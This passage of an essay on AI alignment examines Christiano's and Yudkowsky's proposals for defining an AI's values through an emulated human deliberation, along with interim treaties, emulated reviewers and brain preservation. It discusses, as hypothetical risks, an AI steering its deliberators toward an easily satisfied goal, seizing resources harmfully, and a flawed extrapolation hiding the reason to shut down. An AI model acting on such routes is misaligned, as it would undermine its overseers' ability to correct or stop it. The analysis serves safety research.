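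Christiano replied that the AI could use people's existing understanding of one another, or ask them. His reply is more convincing now than in 2012, because language models have since learned a lot about ordinary human judgement, but they have no examples of what anyone concludes after a thousand years of thought. Christiano later worried that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and he moved towards versions that depend on real people whom the AI protects.

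His essay *Implementing our considered judgment* describes one way of checking predictions. A program answers questions on his behalf, consulting him on a random 1 per cent and predicting what he would have said on the rest. Over 10,000 questions, he would answer about 100 himself. If the program were wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all 100 checks would miss the problem is about 0.6 per cent. If it were wrong once in a thousand answers, the chance is about 90 per cent. The method therefore catches common errors but can miss rare ones, which might include the mistakes that matter most. It also works only for questions he can answer now.

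Another worry is that H would not be the volunteer. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano responds to the objection that minds are too fragile to specify. He argues that fragility helps, because a slightly wrong model soon makes wrong predictions and the recordings rule it out. His argument is strong for behaviour that the recordings cover but weak for slow learning, since a model could match several weeks of recordings and still drift away from the volunteer over decades. He also suggests using the model only to reach a modest instruction, such as asking people what they want when the time comes. That seems wiser, because much less then depends on the model's accuracy.

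### What could go wrong inside the deliberation

Even a perfect model of the volunteer might deliberate badly. Commenters pointed out that a person locked up with one moral question could become resentful and answer out of spite. With unlimited computing power, the volunteer might instead create ideal companions and put off the question for ever. They would also have to create and organise a society while keeping their own values from drifting, which one commenter thought far too hard for one person.

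Christiano expected the volunteer to begin by making a comfortable world and finding colleagues, which would deal with loneliness but not with drift. He also noted that someone with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and said that his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change in that position. Another commenter went further, suggesting that if the deliberators decided selfishness was right, they might tell the AI to serve them instead of the living.

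The AI might also influence the deliberators. Its goal is a high U, so it would benefit if they chose a definition of U that was easy to satisfy. Keeping the AI's messages out of the deliberation would help protect against this, but the deliberators may need to study the AI to evaluate its conduct, and Christiano's construction lets them do so.

Until the AI had learned enough about U, it would have little moral guidance. One commenter feared that the AI might wreck the world while gathering the resources to learn what it should value. Another replied that an AI that could see that controlling the world would raise U could also see that the deliberators would want it to avoid harming people. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the AI learning about human ethics at least as quickly as it learns how to gain power.

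The most serious problem is that the AI would keep pursuing U even if one of these faults had corrupted U. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this with an "escape hatch". The system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were for it to stop, and it would keep checking for outcomes that people would later regret. This safeguard has to work even when the extrapolation is wrong, but the AI would use the same extrapolation to decide whether to stop, so a mistake in it could hide the reason for stopping.

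Values by reference can therefore still work if emulation comes late, because the AI can predict what a deliberation would conclude even if it has not taken place. But people would lose the chance to check the AI's prediction before relying on it. A panel of emulations that arrived ten years late could run part of the deliberation and compare its conclusions with the AI's, but this would not undo any irreversible action the AI had already taken on a false prediction.

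### An interim settlement

People could instead settle only what they need for security, keep every other choice reversible, and let emulated people join the reflection when they are ready. Yudkowsky similarly says his own proposal should not start with an irreversible step. He rejects starting with an AI that gives each individual their own wish, because people could move from collective decisions to individual ones but not back.

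Many choices that look temporary are hard to reverse. If a government allowed companies to create a billion digital people for a trial period, it could hardly end the trial by deleting them. Critics of the long reflection argue that making the world safe may also require permanent decisions about who governs it.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the signatories set the dispute aside without accepting or rejecting any claim. The treaty is still in force. But no country had much to gain by breaking it, while the first claim to other star systems could be worth more than everything on Earth.

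An interim settlement that protected emulated deliberation would have to meet several conditions:

- Inspectors can detect a secret project to build stronger AI, and the signatories can stop it together.
- No single government or company controls the AI systems that enforce the rules.
- Nobody gains permanent rights to resources in space, including through rockets they launched before the settlement.
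- The people who hold power when the emulations are ready still have the authority to change course and are willing to listen.
- The emulated people have enough chips, and nobody can reset them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

The rule for ending the settlement matters as much as its terms. Suppose it bans claims on other stars for 30 years and then lapses unless every signatory renews it. A country that expects to win the race for space can end the ban by refusing. If the ban instead continues until every signatory agrees to end it, any one country can keep it in force forever. Requiring a large majority to renew or end the ban prevents any single country from deciding alone, although a strong enough country could ignore the vote.

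A signatory that pulls ahead of its rivals is the most likely to break the settlement, because their ability to retaliate is what holds it to the terms. Whoever maintains the enforcement systems could also exempt their own side. Even if nobody cheats, the settlement could fail because people who have lived comfortably under interim rules for 50 years may not want to reopen them, and some may have edited their own minds to remove their doubts.

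Emulated people could upset the settlement. If each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most chips could run enough copies to outvote everyone else. Denying copies a vote would decide in advance a moral question that the deliberation was supposed to consider. It seems best to let the first emulated people argue and advise, but to leave the votes with living people until that question is better understood.

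The settlement would have to last until the emulations arrive and finish deliberating. The table allows one year for checks and ten for a panel to live through 50 subjective years at five times human speed.

| Emulations arrive after | The settlement must last | Chance of lasting if the yearly risk of collapse is 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 years | 99% | 89% | 54% |
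| 10 years | 21 years | 98% | 81% | 34% |
| 50 years | 61 years | 94% | 54% | 4% |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. If that were the average life of an interim settlement and the risk of collapse stayed constant, a settlement would have about a 67 per cent chance of lasting 12 years, 50 per cent of lasting 21 and 13 per cent of lasting 61. One treaty is weak evidence, and AI might make enforcement much more reliable, but these figures give a sense of how hard it could be to keep a settlement in place for decades.

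Later emulations would probably run on better hardware. At a speed-up of 145, which existing trends in the links between chips might allow after 20 years, 50 subjective years would take about four months instead of ten years. In the bottom row, a settlement with a 1 per cent yearly risk would then have a 60 per cent chance of lasting long enough, instead of 54 per cent. The gain is small because most of the risk comes from the 50-year wait, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

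A delay of one year, or even ten, therefore need not defeat the purpose of an interim settlement. A delay of 50 years probably would, unless the yearly risk of collapse was 1 per cent or less.

### Reviewing the conclusions afterwards

If humanity doesn't wait for emulation, ordinary people could reflect with the help of AI advisers and act on their conclusions, and emulated people could examine the reasoning later. djbinder doubts that emulated people would add much to what researchers can already learn about human values from language models and living people. Emulation research should yield any useful discoveries about how the brain forms values long before it produces a finished emulation. If people's values differ a great deal, one emulation would represent humanity poorly, so a project would have to scan many volunteers.

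Emulated reviewers would also be expensive. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks at one to five times human speed, each hour of its thinking costs $8,000 to $40,000. djbinder compares this with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. djbinder also thinks researchers can see more of what happens inside an AI model than inside a person, and doubts that even a perfectly copied human would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. These arguments are about the transition to superintelligence, and djbinder accepts that emulations might be desirable in the longer run.

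Unlike a living adviser, an emulation could still think about one question for longer than a human lifetime and start again from the same saved state. Suppose the living have concluded that humanity should fill other galaxies with digital minds. A project could give ten copies of one reviewer the same arguments in ten different orders. If all ten agreed with the conclusion, the arguments probably persuaded them regardless of order. If only five agreed, the order mattered, and the living may have reached their view by accident. This test would measure Yudkowsky's spread directly, whereas an AI could only estimate it.

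The reviewers might also be independent of the AI. If every living person had taken advice from similar AI systems for 20 years, a bias shared by those systems could have affected them all, and surveying them would not reveal it. Someone whose brain was scanned before the advice began would not have absorbed the bias. This is the best reason to want a human reference copy, but it holds only if the AI did not also distort the emulation. On current forecasts, advanced AI would do much of the work of building and checking the emulation, so a project would want several groups to build models from the same scan, using AI systems trained by different developers.

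If reviewers from the 2020s rejected a conclusion reached in the 2070s, it would be hard to tell whether they did so because it was monstrous or because it was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the extrapolated future and give a single yes or no before the AI acted. He was wary of the idea because the past may be a bad judge of the future. People in 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 horrifying, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

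The reviewers would need time to learn the arguments before judging them. Twenty subjective years of study at five times human speed would take four calendar years and cost about $1.4 billion for each reviewer. Their most useful task would be to find faulty steps in the reasoning, because living people could check those for themselves but could not check a bare yes or no.

Late arrival does the least damage to this arrangement, because a review has to come after the thing it reviews, but it still matters how much can be undone. Reviewers who arrived ten years late might get a law or a treaty changed, but they could do nothing about a fleet that had left near the speed of light with fixed instructions. If the fleet could still receive and follow new instructions, even a review 50 years later could affect what it did on arrival.

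### Preserving brains for later

Brain preservation might let people who are alive now become emulated reviewers, even if emulation takes another 50 years. Soon after death, technicians would treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then keep it in cold storage until someone could scan it. This would avoid killing a healthy volunteer, and it could also provide reviewers whose views had formed before superintelligence existed.

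Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey of neuroscientists, also surveyed 334 US doctors in 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for healthcare workers. The doctors considered a hypothetical elderly patient who had asked for preservation and whose brain was preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that the brain was intact down to its synapses and the positions of key molecules. The median doctor gave a 25 per cent chance that the brain still held much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible.

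When the survey asked more generally about some form of future revival, about 28 per cent of the doctors found it plausible, 47 per cent found it implausible, and the rest were neutral. Neurosurgeons were slightly more optimistic than average and palliative care doctors slightly less, but the survey was too small to support firm conclusions about these differences.

The doctors were a little more sceptical than the neuroscientists, whose median answer to a similar question about emulation was 40 per cent. Few of the doctors are likely to study memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston advocates preservation, but that gave the doctors no obvious reason to answer high or low. According to *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, specialists have not agreed on which features of the brain store memories, so nobody can be sure that the chemicals preserve the right ones.

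No one has yet revived a mouse from storage at very low temperatures or emulated one from its preserved brain, let alone shown that it kept its memories. The doctors' scenario also assumed nearly ideal conditions, but many people die far from anyone who could treat their brain within minutes. Even well-preserved brains can be lost in storage. If each brain had a 1 per cent chance of loss every year, about 60 per cent would remain after 50 years.

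Preserving more people would make up for losses in storage, but not for a preservation method that doesn't work. If 1,000 people chose preservation, about 600 brains might still exist when emulation arrived, enough for a large and varied panel. But if the chemicals destroy something that memory depends on, they have probably destroyed it in all of them.
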